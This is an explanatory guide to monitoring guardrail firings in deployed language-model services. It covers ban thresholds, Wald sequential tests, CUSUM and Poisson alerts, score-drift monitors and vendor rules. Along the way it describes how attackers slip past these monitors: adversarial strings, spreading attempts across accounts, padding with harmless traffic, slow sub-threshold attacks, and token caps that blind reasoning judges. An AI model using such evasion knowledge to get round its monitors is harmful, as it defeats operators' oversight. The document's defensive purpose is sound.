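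### Why few firings do not mean few successful attacks

A block normally means that an attempt failed. Attacks that succeeded are mostly missing from the list of blocks because the guardrail let them through. Because of this selection effect, a short list of blocks is not evidence that few attacks succeeded.

In the invented deployment, the guardrail blocks 80 hostile requests a day and misses 20. If attackers find a better wording and the detection rate falls to 10%, it blocks 10 and misses 90. Total firings in the log drop from 280 to 210, even though more than four times as many attacks get past the guardrail. The model may refuse some of those 90, but *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that prompt-injection detectors missed most of the attacks that worked on the target models.

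An operator can also misjudge from the log which attacks are common. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one detector on 500 jailbreaks built from automatically evolved templates and 500 that used an added string of text. On one model, it caught 478 of the first kind and one of the second. An operator who judged by firings alone would think the first kind was 478 times as common.

A block does not prove that an attack failed. An assistant might send sixty fraudulent emails before the output guardrail blocks its closing message. The log would then show a block, even though the emails had already been delivered.

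Axelsson called being reassured by the absence of an alarm the base-rate fallacy in reverse. In the invented deployment, about 99,720 requests a day cause no firing, and 99.98% of them are harmless. That is only slightly higher than the 99.9% there would be without a guardrail. A firing multiplies the odds that a request is hostile by 400, while the absence of one only divides them by five.

To find out what got through, an operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the guardrail. Reading a random sample of allowed requests works in principle, but it is slow because only about one in 5,000 would be hostile. Complaints from outside are often faster. In the fake bank email case, any of the sixty recipients could have reported the message, whether or not the guardrail had fired on earlier attempts.

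## Repeated firings from one account

In the fake bank email case, it took three blocks on one account to alert the analyst. Stateful monitoring, or judging a request together with earlier ones, can also reveal attacks whose individual requests look unremarkable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason for keeping prompts and outputs from the company's most capable models for 30 days. One of its examples is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work.

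### The argument that logging is a defence

Most attempts to get past a good guardrail fail, so a determined attacker has to try many times. Each failed attempt makes the guardrail fire, and the log ties the firings to the attacker's account, so the operator can suspend the account before an attempt succeeds. If all of this holds and somebody acts on the log, a guardrail that an attacker could eventually beat can still protect a service.

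Suppose each attempt to get past the guardrail has a 0.1% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 attempts. If the operator bans the account after 10 attempts, the chance falls to 1%, even though the guardrail itself is no better. The attacker would then need about 100 accounts to make 1,000 attempts.

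The result depends heavily on how good the guardrail is:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of success within 10 attempts | Accounts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 100 |
| 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 10% | 65% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 89% | 1.1 |

The guardrail in the invented deployment misses 20% of harmful requests. If an attacker only needed to get past it, a ban after 10 attempts would usually come too late. The model might still refuse a request that gets through, which would lower the attacker's chances, but bans are most useful when the guardrail is already hard to get past.

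### Do attackers need many attempts?

Attackers can learn from each block, so their later attempts may be better than their first. They can also copy jailbreaks from other people. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, point out that people with no harmful plans of their own may find and share them. Someone who copies a working jailbreak may succeed on the first attempt, with no earlier firings for the operator to notice.

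An operator can reduce this problem by fixing jailbreaks quickly. The hypothetical developer in that paper pays people to report them, buys them on black markets and updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. The paper also simulates a jailbreak that works on any question and that nobody fixes. With its example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit, but that delay exists only because the simulated attackers need weeks of help from the model. The fake bank email took one request, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few.

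In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) recommend monitoring batches of requests as well as individual ones for attacks that take many attempts. They expect that repeated flags would get a standard account banned.

### Does the log capture the failures?

Some attempts fail without a firing because the model itself refuses them. Suppose the operator bans an account at its tenth firing, but only half of the failed attempts cause a firing. The attacker then gets about 20 attempts instead of 10, and the chance of success doubles to 2%. Counting refusals too would prevent some of the extra attempts, although refusals are harder to detect reliably.

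A company must also link firings to the right person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that companies building on its models send a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user. For visitors who haven't logged in, a company can send a session ID instead, but a ban on that ID may last only until the visitor starts another session. Microsoft's *Abuse Monitoring* describes a similar limit in the company's healthcare agent service, which can block a signed-in user after several problematic prompts but can block only the conversation if the user is anonymous.

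If forty employees share one login, their harmless firings add up in one record, and banning the account over one employee's use also cuts off the other thirty-nine.

### Can the operator act in time?

A ban after 10 attempts stops an attacker at 10 only if a person or program counts the attempts as they happen. If a program checks the log every ten minutes and an attacker's script sends two attempts a second, the attacker can make 1,200 attempts between checks. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. A limit of one request every ten seconds would cut this to 60 attempts and a 6% chance. Operators can therefore get much of the benefit of immediate counting from a rate limit, even if the log search is slow.

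Network security offers some evidence that stopping probes early helps. Attackers often run a portscan before breaking into a network, contacting many addresses to find a vulnerable machine. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) studied traffic at two research laboratories, one of which automatically blocked scanners. That laboratory reported that attackers usually compromised a machine within a few hours when the blocking failed, compared with days to weeks when it was in place. This was the laboratory's own account, not a controlled experiment, and the blocking delayed break-ins without preventing them.

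### What a ban costs the attacker

A banned attacker can open another account, so the value of a ban depends on how hard that is. Clymer and colleagues measure this difficulty in time. In their proposed evaluation, a red team tries to get harmful answers from a protected model. When the system would ban the testers, it instead notifies them and adds a penalty to the time they have spent, because a real ban would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. A separate red team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get around the developer's identity checks. Experts then adjust the penalty to account for methods that this second team can't legally use.

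The paper puts these times into a model of the attacker's chances:

P_after(r/Q + E(r)) = P_before(r/Q)

Here, r is the number of harmful requests the attacker needs answered, Q is how many the attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time spent evading the safeguards. P_before and P_after are the chances that the whole plan succeeds after a given time, without and with safeguards. The equation means that safeguards make an attacker wait longer for the same chance of success.

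Suppose someone needs 30 answers and could get three a day from an unprotected model, so the work would take ten days. With safeguards, they first have to find a jailbreak that works on all 30 questions, and bans force them to use 100 accounts to find it. If each of the 99 replacement accounts takes two hours to set up, that adds 198 hours, or about 25 eight-hour days. The plan now takes 35 days, and someone willing to spend only three weeks would give up. If a new account takes two minutes, the bans add just over three hours and would deter almost nobody.

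The attacker in this example needs a new identity for each account, so identity checks matter as much as the ban threshold. *Safety best practices* suggests requiring users to log in and notes that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. A later section covers attackers who spread their attempts over many accounts. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer and call their own model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, so their paper shows how to measure how much a ban hinders an attacker but doesn't give a real figure.

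### A rule of three firings a day

A rule for banning accounts must also rarely affect harmless customers. Suppose the company in the invented deployment raises an alert whenever an account causes three firings in a day.

A hostile account sends 20 harmful requests a day and causes about 16 firings, so it almost certainly triggers the rule. On average, the third firing comes after 3.75 requests, but there is a 49% chance that at least one harmful request has got past the guardrail by then. An analyst who receives the alert should therefore look at what the account did between the firings.

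A harmless account sends 20 requests a day, each with a 0.2% chance of a firing. The chance of three or more firings in a day is about 9 in a million. Across 4,995 harmless accounts, this produces 0.044 false alerts a day, or about one every three weeks. If all five hostile accounts are active, about 99% of that day's alerts are correct. If every firing raised an alert, only 29% of alerts would be correct.

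Harmless accounts differ, but this calculation treats them as all alike. Suppose 50 of them belong to companies that train office staff to recognize fraud, and the guardrail fires on 5% of their requests. Each has a 7.5% chance of reaching three firings in a day, so together they cause nearly four false alerts a day. The share of correct alerts falls to 57%.

The operator could easily miss this problem when testing the guardrail, because the 50 accounts raise the average false positive rate only from 0.20% to 0.25%. False alerts nevertheless become about 86 times as common, since a rule that counts repeated firings is sensitive to the few accounts that trigger the guardrail most often.

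Different thresholds for different customers would help. If the company verifies what these 50 customers do and sets their threshold at five firings a day, they cause a false alert about once every eight days. A hostile account that causes 16 firings a day would still trigger the rule. However, an attacker who takes over one of the 50 accounts could cause four firings a day without an alert.

Fixed counts are also unfair to large customers. A business that sends 2,000 harmless requests a day gets about four false firings, and would trigger the rule on roughly three days in four. Jung and colleagues had a similar problem with portscans. The number of failed connections did not clearly separate scanners from other machines, but the proportion of failures did. At the larger laboratory, about 99.5% of the machines already known to be hostile had failed to connect to every local machine they tried,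 partly because of a firewall. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is nearly circular, because they used the same property to label some of the machines they then tested their detector on. Still, an operator should count allowed requests as well as firings.

### Sequential tests

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, describes a more principled way to decide when the evidence is sufficient. The investigator chooses how much risk of each wrong decision to accept, then keeps collecting observations until they are strong enough to support one decision or the other, rather than fixing the number of observations in advance.

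For a guardrail, the two decisions are to raise an alert on an account or to clear it. The test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1 and measures how much better the account's record fits a hostile user than a harmless one. As in the previous section, each firing in the invented deployment multiplies the ratio by 400, and each allowed request divides it by about five.

Suppose the company is willing to raise an alert on 1 in 10,000 harmless accounts and to clear 1 in 100 hostile ones. Wald's approximate formulas for the two limits are:

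- Alert when the ratio reaches (1 − 0.01) ÷ 0.0001 = 9,900.
- Clear the account when the ratio falls to 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.0001), or about 0.01.

Here is how the test would judge two accounts:

| Request | First account | Ratio | Second account | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked | 400 | Allowed | 0.2 |
| 2 | Allowed | 80 | Allowed | 0.04 |
| 3 | Blocked | 32,000 (alert) | Allowed | 0.008 (clear) |

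Wald and Wolfowitz proved that a test like this needs, on average, no more observations than any other test with the same error rates. In the portscan study, a sequential test usually detected a scanner after four or five connection attempts, while the laboratories' existing software flagged a machine only after it had tried 20 addresses.

A cleared account can't stay cleared forever, because someone may steal its password the next day. If the company restarts the test after each clearance, a harmless account goes through six or seven tests a day, and each could produce a false alert. In this example, there would be about one false alert every two and a half days, more than under the three-a-day rule. Hostile accounts would trigger an alert after about 2.6 requests, compared with 3.75 under that rule.

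The test also depends on an accurate assumption about how hostile accounts behave. The figure of 400 assumes that hostile users send only harmful requests. Suppose the company wants to catch accounts on which only one request in ten is harmful. The guardrail would fire on about 8.2% of their requests, so each firing now multiplies the ratio by 41 and each allowed request reduces it by only 8%. If the two limits stay the same and the test restarts each morning, an account that sends 20 requests a day triggers an alert at its third firing of the day.

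The three-a-day rule is therefore a sequential test with these assumptions and a daily restart. Writing it as a test lets the company see the assumptions and change them. For instance, the company could stop restarting the test at midnight, so that two firings late in the evening and one the next morning count together. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Jung, Schechter and Berger, 2004) criticizes fixed thresholds over a set period because they can miss slow scanners.

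The test can be adjusted for the fraud trainers too. The guardrail fires on 5% of their harmless requests, so a firing on one of their accounts multiplies the ratio by only about 1.6. Three firings in a row multiply it by about 4, whereas three on an ordinary account multiply it by 68,000. Counting firings is therefore nearly useless for these customers, so an analyst has to read the requests.

Repeated firings on one account often share a cause. Suppose a shop owner asks for a payment reminder, the guardrail wrongly blocks it, and the owner rewords the request twice. The log contains three firings with one cause, but the test treats them as three independent events. An operator could count closely similar requests within a few minutes as one firing. But this would also hide an attacker who rewords a prompt, so it may be better to have a person review such cases than to ignore the repeats.

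### Elastic's rules

Most rules in use are simpler than a sequential test. Elastic's rule, last updated on 25 September 2026, runs every ten minutes on the previous 60 minutes of Bedrock logs and raises an alert for any user with more than five high-confidence content blocks. It counts blocks in categories including hate, violence and prompt attacks.

In the invented deployment, this rule would detect a hostile account that sent its 20 requests within an hour, assuming the guardrail blocked with high confidence. It would never detect the account if it spread those requests evenly over the day. False alerts would be very rare. Even if the 50 fraud trainers each sent their 20 requests within an hour, they would cause about one every two months.

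The rule counts expanded rows rather than requests. A blocked request that matched three categories adds at least three to the total, so two such requests are enough to trigger an alert. The searches also overlap, so the same burst of blocks can trigger the rule in several consecutive runs. An operator can find out how many users are causing trouble by counting distinct users instead of alerts.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* has a much lower threshold of more than one violation in 60 minutes. If every harmless account in the invented deployment sent its daily requests within one hour, this rule would cause nearly four false alerts a day, even without the fraud trainers. The rule also counts violations separately for each model, so a user with one violation on each of two models doesn't trigger it. An operator who wants a user's total across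 models would have to change the query.

Elastic's *Unusual High Word Policy Blocks Detected* applies the "more than five" threshold to a filter for profanity and other forbidden words. A user who swears a lot could reach six blocks in an hour far more easily than a user who sends harmless requests to a prompt-attack filter. None of the three queries compares users with their own past behavior or with similar users, although two have "unusual" in their titles. Operators should treat the thresholds as starting points and test them on their own logs.

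Elastic's rule only raises an alert. The company tells analysts to check whether the user is testing a new model or an updated policy, and suggests disabling or limiting the account during an investigation.

### Microsoft's abuse score

Microsoft's documentation from July 2025 describes a dashboard that gives operators an abuse score from 0 to 1 for each potentially abusive user, based on the user's requests and behavior. The dashboard also shows how the score has changed, along with the number and proportion of abusive requests in each category. The proportion helps operators assess large customers, who can accumulate many firings by chance.

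The score works only if the operator sends a user ID with each request and sets up a database to store the results. Microsoft recommends checking other signals before slowing down or suspending a user. The documentation doesn't explain how to convert the score into a probability, so a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of abuse.

Microsoft also monitors the companies that use its models. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, recurring jailbreak attempts are likely to raise the severity score because they suggest intent. Microsoft then reviews flagged cases, using automated or human review, before deciding what to do. Its healthcare agent service acts sooner, automatically blocking users after several problematic prompts "in a short period". Microsoft doesn't say how many prompts trigger a block. The customer can see who was blocked and unblock them.

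### OpenAI's warnings and cut-offs

A model provider often can't see who is using its customer's product. All 5,000 accounts in the invented deployment might look to OpenAI like one organization sending 100,000 requests a day.

For GPT-5, OpenAI classifies requests by risk. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails the organization a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. In a deployment with 5,000 users, five hostile users could therefore cause everyone else to lose the assistant.

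Safety identifiers are meant to prevent this. If the company sends one for each user, OpenAI can block the user responsible without blocking the others. It can also delay a suspicious user's answer while it runs further checks. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation, so an operator who counts these notices as firings would make a user's record look worse than it is.

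OpenAI blocks an identifier only when it is highly confident of a violation, and currently applies these blocks to suspicious biological or chemical activity. It cannot currently unblock an identifier, even one blocked by mistake. The block affects only that identifier, so, as with any other ban, a blocked user may be able to return with a new account. OpenAI warns its customers to prevent this.

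OpenAI's rules for hacking-related requests are more forgiving. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity above a threshold can lead to a seven-day loss of access. This may affect the whole organization unless it uses safety identifiers, in which case only the user concerned may lose access, after warnings and a human review. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security work, and customers can ask support to restore their access before the seven days are up.

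Seven days is a long time for an attacker who can keep trying. Someone who makes 20 attempts a day, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 13% chance of succeeding at least once in that time. The delay makes more sense as protection for the organization, which needs time to find the user responsible. If the organization keeps its own log, it can act much faster than OpenAI because it knows which account sent each request.

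### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans.

These numbers don't show what share of bans were mistaken. The overturned bans are 10.6% of appeals but only 0.4% of all bans, and about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. Some harmless users may not have appealed, perhaps because they could open another account, while some hostile users probably appealed in the hope of getting back in. Anthropic's reviewers can also wrongly uphold or overturn a ban, and some of the appeals they decided in those six months may have concerned earlier bans.

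In the first half of 2025, Anthropic received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, or 2.9% of appeals. The higher share in 2026 could mean that Anthropic was banning more harmless users, that it was reviewing appeals more carefully, or that a different group of users was appealing. To estimate its error rate, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed.

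The total doesn't show how often guardrail firings lead to bans either. Anthropic can ban users for harmful requests, but also for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several ways of finding violations on Claude.ai, including classifiers, user reports, and comparing uploaded images with known child sexual abuse material. A classifier's flag is a guardrail firing, and an image match arguably is too, but a user's report is not.

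The total number of bans can exceed the number of attackers, because one person can use many accounts. If someone goes through 100 accounts to make 1,000 attempts, the provider records 100 bans for one person. A large number of bans could therefore mean that the provider is catching many attackers, or that a smaller number of them can easily replace their accounts.

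## Spikes in firings across a whole service

Rules that count firings per account can miss an attack spread over many accounts, because no single account causes enough firings to trigger an alert. The total for the whole service still rises. A spike is a total well above the baseline, which is the number of firings the operator expects for that hour given how busy the service is. To detect spikes, the operator must estimate the baseline and decide how far above it the total must be to trigger an alert.

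The invented deployment averages 280 firings a day, or 11.7 an hour. The first calculations below assume steady traffic of about 4,167 requests an hour.

### Count and share

More firings may only mean more requests. Microsoft's monitoring dashboard shows the number of blocked requests and the block rate side by side, and the two can point in opposite directions:

| Hour | Requests | Firings | Share |
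|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,167 | 12 | 0.29% |
| Busy | 8,400 | 24 | 0.29% |
| Quiet | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |

The quiet hour is the suspicious one. At the usual share of 0.28%, its 1,000 requests would cause about three firings, and the chance of 12 or more is about 1 in 27,000. An operator who looks only at the count would worry about the busy hour instead, when nothing unusual happened.

The share of requests that trigger a guardrail can also mislead on its own. If only 100 requests arrive in an hour, a single false positive brings the share to 1%. It is safer to multiply the hour's requests by the usual share and compare that expected number of firings with the actual number.

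An attacker could keep down the share of requests that cause a firing by also sending harmless requests. Hiding 5 extra firings an hour in the invented deployment would take about 6,200 harmless requests an hour. That would more than double the service's traffic, so the operator should watch total traffic as well.

### A fixed number

The simplest rule has no baseline. The company might, say, raise an alert whenever there are 50 firings in an hour. This would catch a very large attack, but an attacker who added 5 firings an hour would raise the average only to 16.7 and never trigger it. If the business later grew to four times its size, the average would be 47 an hour, and the rule would raise a false alert in about one hour out of three.

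A lower number doesn't solve the problem. At 15 an hour, the company would get about five false alerts a day.

### A Poisson limit

A better rule starts from how much the count varies by chance. If firings occur independently and at a steady average rate λ, the number in an hour follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k firings) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is the square root of λ, or 3.4 for the invented deployment. A common alert threshold is three standard deviations above the average, which here is 11.7 + 3 × 3.4, or about 22.

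Summing the formula's probabilities for 22 or more firings gives 0.46%, so the company would get a false alert about once every 218 hours, or nine days.

If an attacker adds 5 firings an hour, λ rises to 16.7, and the chance of reaching 22 firings in any one hour is about 12%. On average, the alert comes after about 8 hours. By then the attacker has sent about 50 harmful requests, and the guardrail has missed about 10 of them.

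### A cumulative sum

The Poisson limit treats each hour separately. Six hours in a row with 19 firings each would be very unlikely by chance, but none of them would trigger an alert. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the excess over from one hour to the next:

S = max(0, previous S + count − 14.05), with an alert when S reaches 20

The number 14.05 comes from comparing how well the usual rate of 11.7 and an attack rate of 16.7 explain a count of k firings.

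1. The count is (16.7 ÷ 11.7)ᵏ × e^(−5) times as likely under the attack as under the usual rate. This is a likelihood ratio, as in Wald's test for single accounts.
2. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.356 × k − 5.
3. Dividing by 0.356 gives k − 14.05.

An hour therefore counts as evidence for an attack if it has 15 or more firings, and as evidence against one otherwise. Without the "max(0, ...)", a quiet week would push S far below zero and delay detection of a later attack.

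In this example, an attacker starts adding 5 firings an hour, on average, in hour 3:

| Hour | Count | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.90 |
| 5 | 19 | 8.85 |
| 6 | 14 | 8.80 |
| 7 | 18 | 12.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 14.70 |
| 9 | 20 | 20.65 (alert) |

The CUSUM raises an alert in the seventh hour of the attack, although no hour reached 22 firings. The CUSUM and the Poisson limit both take about 8 hours on average to detect an attack of this size.

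The CUSUM's advantage is fewer false alerts. According to the standard bound given in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), false alerts are at least eʰ steps apart on average if the alert level is h on the logarithmic scale. Here h is 20 × 0.356, or about 7.1, so the average gap is at least 1,230 hours, or 51 days.

*Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) uses a standard argument to prove a bound of this kind. For each hour in which an attack might have started, one can calculate a likelihood ratio from that hour to the present. The CUSUM tracks the largest of these ratios, which cannot exceed their sum. Without an attack, that sum grows by an average of 1 an hour, so it needs at least eʰ hours on average to reach eʰ. The bound is conservative, and a closer approximation for this deployment puts false alerts around 250 days apart.

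The operator could also raise the Poisson limit to 25, which would reduce false alerts to about one every three months, but the same attack would then take about 29 hours to detect. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his proof that the CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay among rules with the same average time between false alerts, when that time is long.

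This result applies when the attack is the size the CUSUM was designed to detect. If an attacker adds 20 firings an hour, the Poisson limit usually detects the attack in the first hour, while the CUSUM often takes two. An operator can run both and accept slightly more false alerts.

False alerts that average 51 days apart can also come much closer together. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alert is roughly exponential for rules like these, so the chance of one in any given week is about 13%. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) instead sets the threshold from the probability of a false alert within a fixed period, which may be easier to explain to a manager.

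### What breaks the model

Real traffic varies with the time of day. If the company's customers work office hours, the noon average might be twice the daily average, at 23.4 firings an hour. The Poisson limit of 22 would then raise a false alert on almost two noons out of three, and the CUSUM would reach 20 within two or three hours of the daily peak. At night, when the average might be 3 an hour, an attacker could add 5 without coming near the limit.

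Calculating the expected number of firings from each hour's requests corrects for much of this. If an operator also keeps baselines by time of week, it is better to pool similar hours than to keep a separate baseline for each one. Four weeks of data provide only four counts for each hour of the week, so an average of 11.7 would typically be off by about 1.7.

Firings also come in bursts, because a customer whose harmless request is blocked often tries again. If every cause produced three firings within the hour instead of one, while the average stayed at 11.7, the Poisson limit would raise a false alert about every 22 hours instead of every nine days. Counting accounts with at least one firing, instead of counting firings, removes most of this effect.

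A product launch can change both the number of requests and their type. If the small-business assistant adds a tool for writing fiction, its users will start asking for stories about murders and robberies, and the usual share of 0.28% will no longer apply. The operator should mark the launch date on the chart and collect a new baseline from then on.

Small errors in the baseline affect the CUSUM more than the Poisson limit because the CUSUM adds them up. If the true average is 13 an hour instead of 11.7, the Poisson limit gives a false alert every three days instead of every nine. The CUSUM's time between false alerts shrinks from around 250 days to about ten, by the approximation used above.

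Updating the baseline continuously would correct such errors, but an attack that lasts long enough would then become part of the baseline. Operators can limit this by leaving out hours that analysts have linked to an attack and by having a person approve any large change to the baseline.

### Monitoring scores instead of firings

An operator who stores a score for every request can look for changes in the scores before more requests cross the threshold. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on four guardrail classifiers. Leong's monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 90% of the earlier scores were below 0.2 but only 60% of the latest ones are, the gap at that point is 0.3.

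Leong set each alert threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts. In the main test, each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new type. There were five types:

- harmful prompts in new wording
- prompts that mix languages
- harmful text inside long, harmless passages
- real jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with an added string of text that a computer had optimized to fool a classifier

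With four classifiers, two window sizes and 20 repetitions, this made 800 runs.

The monitor raised an alert in every run, but Leong counted only the 694 runs (86.8%) in which the alert came after the change and the monitor raised none on a matching stream with no change. With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The monitor raised false alerts on 2% to 9.5% of the harmless streams, depending on the classifier.

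The best monitor settings may differ between guardrails. With Llama Guard 3, detecting rewording took about 70 prompts and detecting the optimized strings took 28. With a smaller DeBERTa-based classifier, rewording took 28 prompts and the optimized strings took 37.

These figures make detection look easier than it would be in a real service, because the stream switched suddenly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The long passages were also a poor test because the software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful part from two-thirds of those passages.

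A further simulation is closer to a real attack. Leong mixed a constant share of the new prompts into the DeBERTa classifier's harmless traffic and compared several rules, including a CUSUM on the scores:

| | KS monitor | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest share detected in at least 80% of streams | 20% | 4% |
| Average delay at that share | 365 prompts | 931 prompts |
| Average delay at a 12% share | 1,421 prompts (detected in 55% of streams) | 88 prompts |

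The CUSUM clearly did better, but there were only 20 streams for each share, the scores came from a simple statistical model, and each rule started exactly when the attack did. Even 4% is a large share, equal to 167 harmful requests an hour in the invented deployment, where 931 requests arrive in about 13 minutes. The attacker who adds 5 firings an hour accounts for only about 0.15% of traffic, far below any share in the simulation.

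Evidence conflicts on how the CUSUM handles varied traffic. Leong combined 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing. The KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after recalibration on representative traffic. In that run, the CUSUM raised a false alarm on nearly every stream. In another run of nominally the same experiment, the CUSUM's false alarm rate barely changed, from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong couldn't reconcile the two results and doesn't claim that the CUSUM is robust.

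The first result is plausible because a CUSUM will eventually raise an alert if ordinary traffic scores even slightly above its reference value. An operator should run one on several weeks of real traffic before turning on its alerts.

### Separate thresholds by category and severity

A surge in a rare category can be hard to detect from the total number of firings. Suppose requests about weapons cause one firing every two hours, and an attacker adds 5 an hour. A rule on the total takes about 8 hours to detect the increase. A separate rule that raises an alert at 5 weapons firings in an hour usually detects it within two hours, and under the Poisson model it gives a false alert about once every 242 days.

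Operators should check which categories their tools cover. Microsoft's dashboard, as documented in July 2025, breaks blocks down into hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, so it would not show a wave of prompt injections separately.

The number of firings needed to raise an alert can depend on their severity. A single severe firing about weapons might justify an alert, while mild insults might only need a weekly review of the trend. Microsoft's severity charts include all flagged content, not just what the filter blocked, so they can show a rise in milder content that a count of blocks would miss.

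Every extra threshold adds false alerts. Six categories with four severity levels each make 24 separate counts, each with its own threshold. If each threshold produces a false alert every nine days, the company gets between two and three a day. To keep the total at one every nine days, each threshold can produce only about one every 218 days.

Leong makes a similar point about running several detectors at once and describes the usual correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of detectors. Most operators would do better to monitor only a few categories, chosen because a surge in them would change what the operator does.

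### Alerts on falls

A sudden fall in firings can mean that attackers have left, but it can also result from a guardrail outage, lost log records or new wording that the guardrail misses. These problems may not produce an error message.

The same Poisson formula gives a lower limit for the hourly count. In the invented deployment, an hour with no firings would happen by chance about once in 14 years, so one such hour should trigger an immediate alert. An alert set at two firings or fewer would give a false alarm about once every 62 days. At night, when the average might be 3 firings an hour, an hour with none is common, so the operator has to combine counts from several hours.

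Partial failures are harder to see. Leong describes one in guardrails that use a reasoning model as a judge. Such a model reasons in hidden text before answering, and operators often cap the total length to save money. When Leong set the cap at 16 tokens, three models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) used all 16 on hidden text and returned no valid scores for 100 prompts. If the operator's software treats an empty answer as "safe", every request gets through.

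A slightly higher cap may be worse, because the guardrail can appear to work. Leong's fitted curve predicts that o3 would score nearly all simple harmless prompts at 80 tokens, but the model returned a valid score for only 13% of harmful prompts with an optimized string attached. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of harmfulness from that of length, but either way the guardrail would fail mostly on attacks.

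In the invented deployment, a drop in the detection rate to 10% would lower the average only from 11.7 to about 8.8 firings an hour. An alert at two firings or fewer would take more than five days to notice. A downward CUSUM is much faster:

S = max(0, previous S + 10.15 − count), with an alert at 24.5

It has the same 51-day bound on false alerts and detects the fall in about 18 hours.

Firings and alerts can also decline gradually because staff keep adding exceptions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions meant to suppress false positives accumulate and persist in detection rule collections. An expiry date on each exception would force someone to decide whether it is still needed.

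| Rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Very large attacks | Anything smaller; gives false alerts as the service grows |
| Poisson limit on the count | Sudden surges | Small attacks, and attacks at quiet times |
| Poisson limit adjusted for traffic | A rise in the share of requests blocked, even at night | Small attacks, and attacks padded with harmless requests |
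| CUSUM | Small rises that last for hours | Small, brief bursts; gives false alerts if the baseline is wrong |
| Limit for each category | Surges in rare categories | Attacks spread across categories |
| KS monitor on scores | Large changes in traffic, even below the firing threshold | Attacks that make up a small share of traffic |
| Lower limit or downward CUSUM | Broken guardrails, lost logs and new wordings | Failures that leave the number of firings steady |

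### Alert fatigue

Each of these rules depends on somebody reading the alerts. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks. They then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and four did not.

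The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. Other answers varied widely. One survey respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts, while another found 50 in every 200. The researchers recruited participants through managers they could reach, so the sample may not represent the profession. They also note an earlier interview study in which analysts did not consider false positives a major problem.

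Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a false alarm. Several interviewees separated false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened, from "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. At one customer that sold furniture, each sale of a "drop table" set off an alarm for a database attack, because "DROP TABLE" is also a command that deletes data. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. Firings on the fraud trainers' requests are similar, because the requests match the rule but are legitimate.

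Sometimes nobody tells the analysts about a change. One team investigated a huge rise in a type of network traffic and eventually learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool. Another interviewee described asking a customer why a server had "gone quiet", which is the network equivalent of an alert on a drop in guardrail firings.

Ignoring an alert can have serious consequences. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, where a new detection tool had found the malware. One team passed the alarm to another, which took no action.

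Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analyzed 115 million alerts from one operations centre over four years. That is about 79,000 a day, more than any team could read individually.

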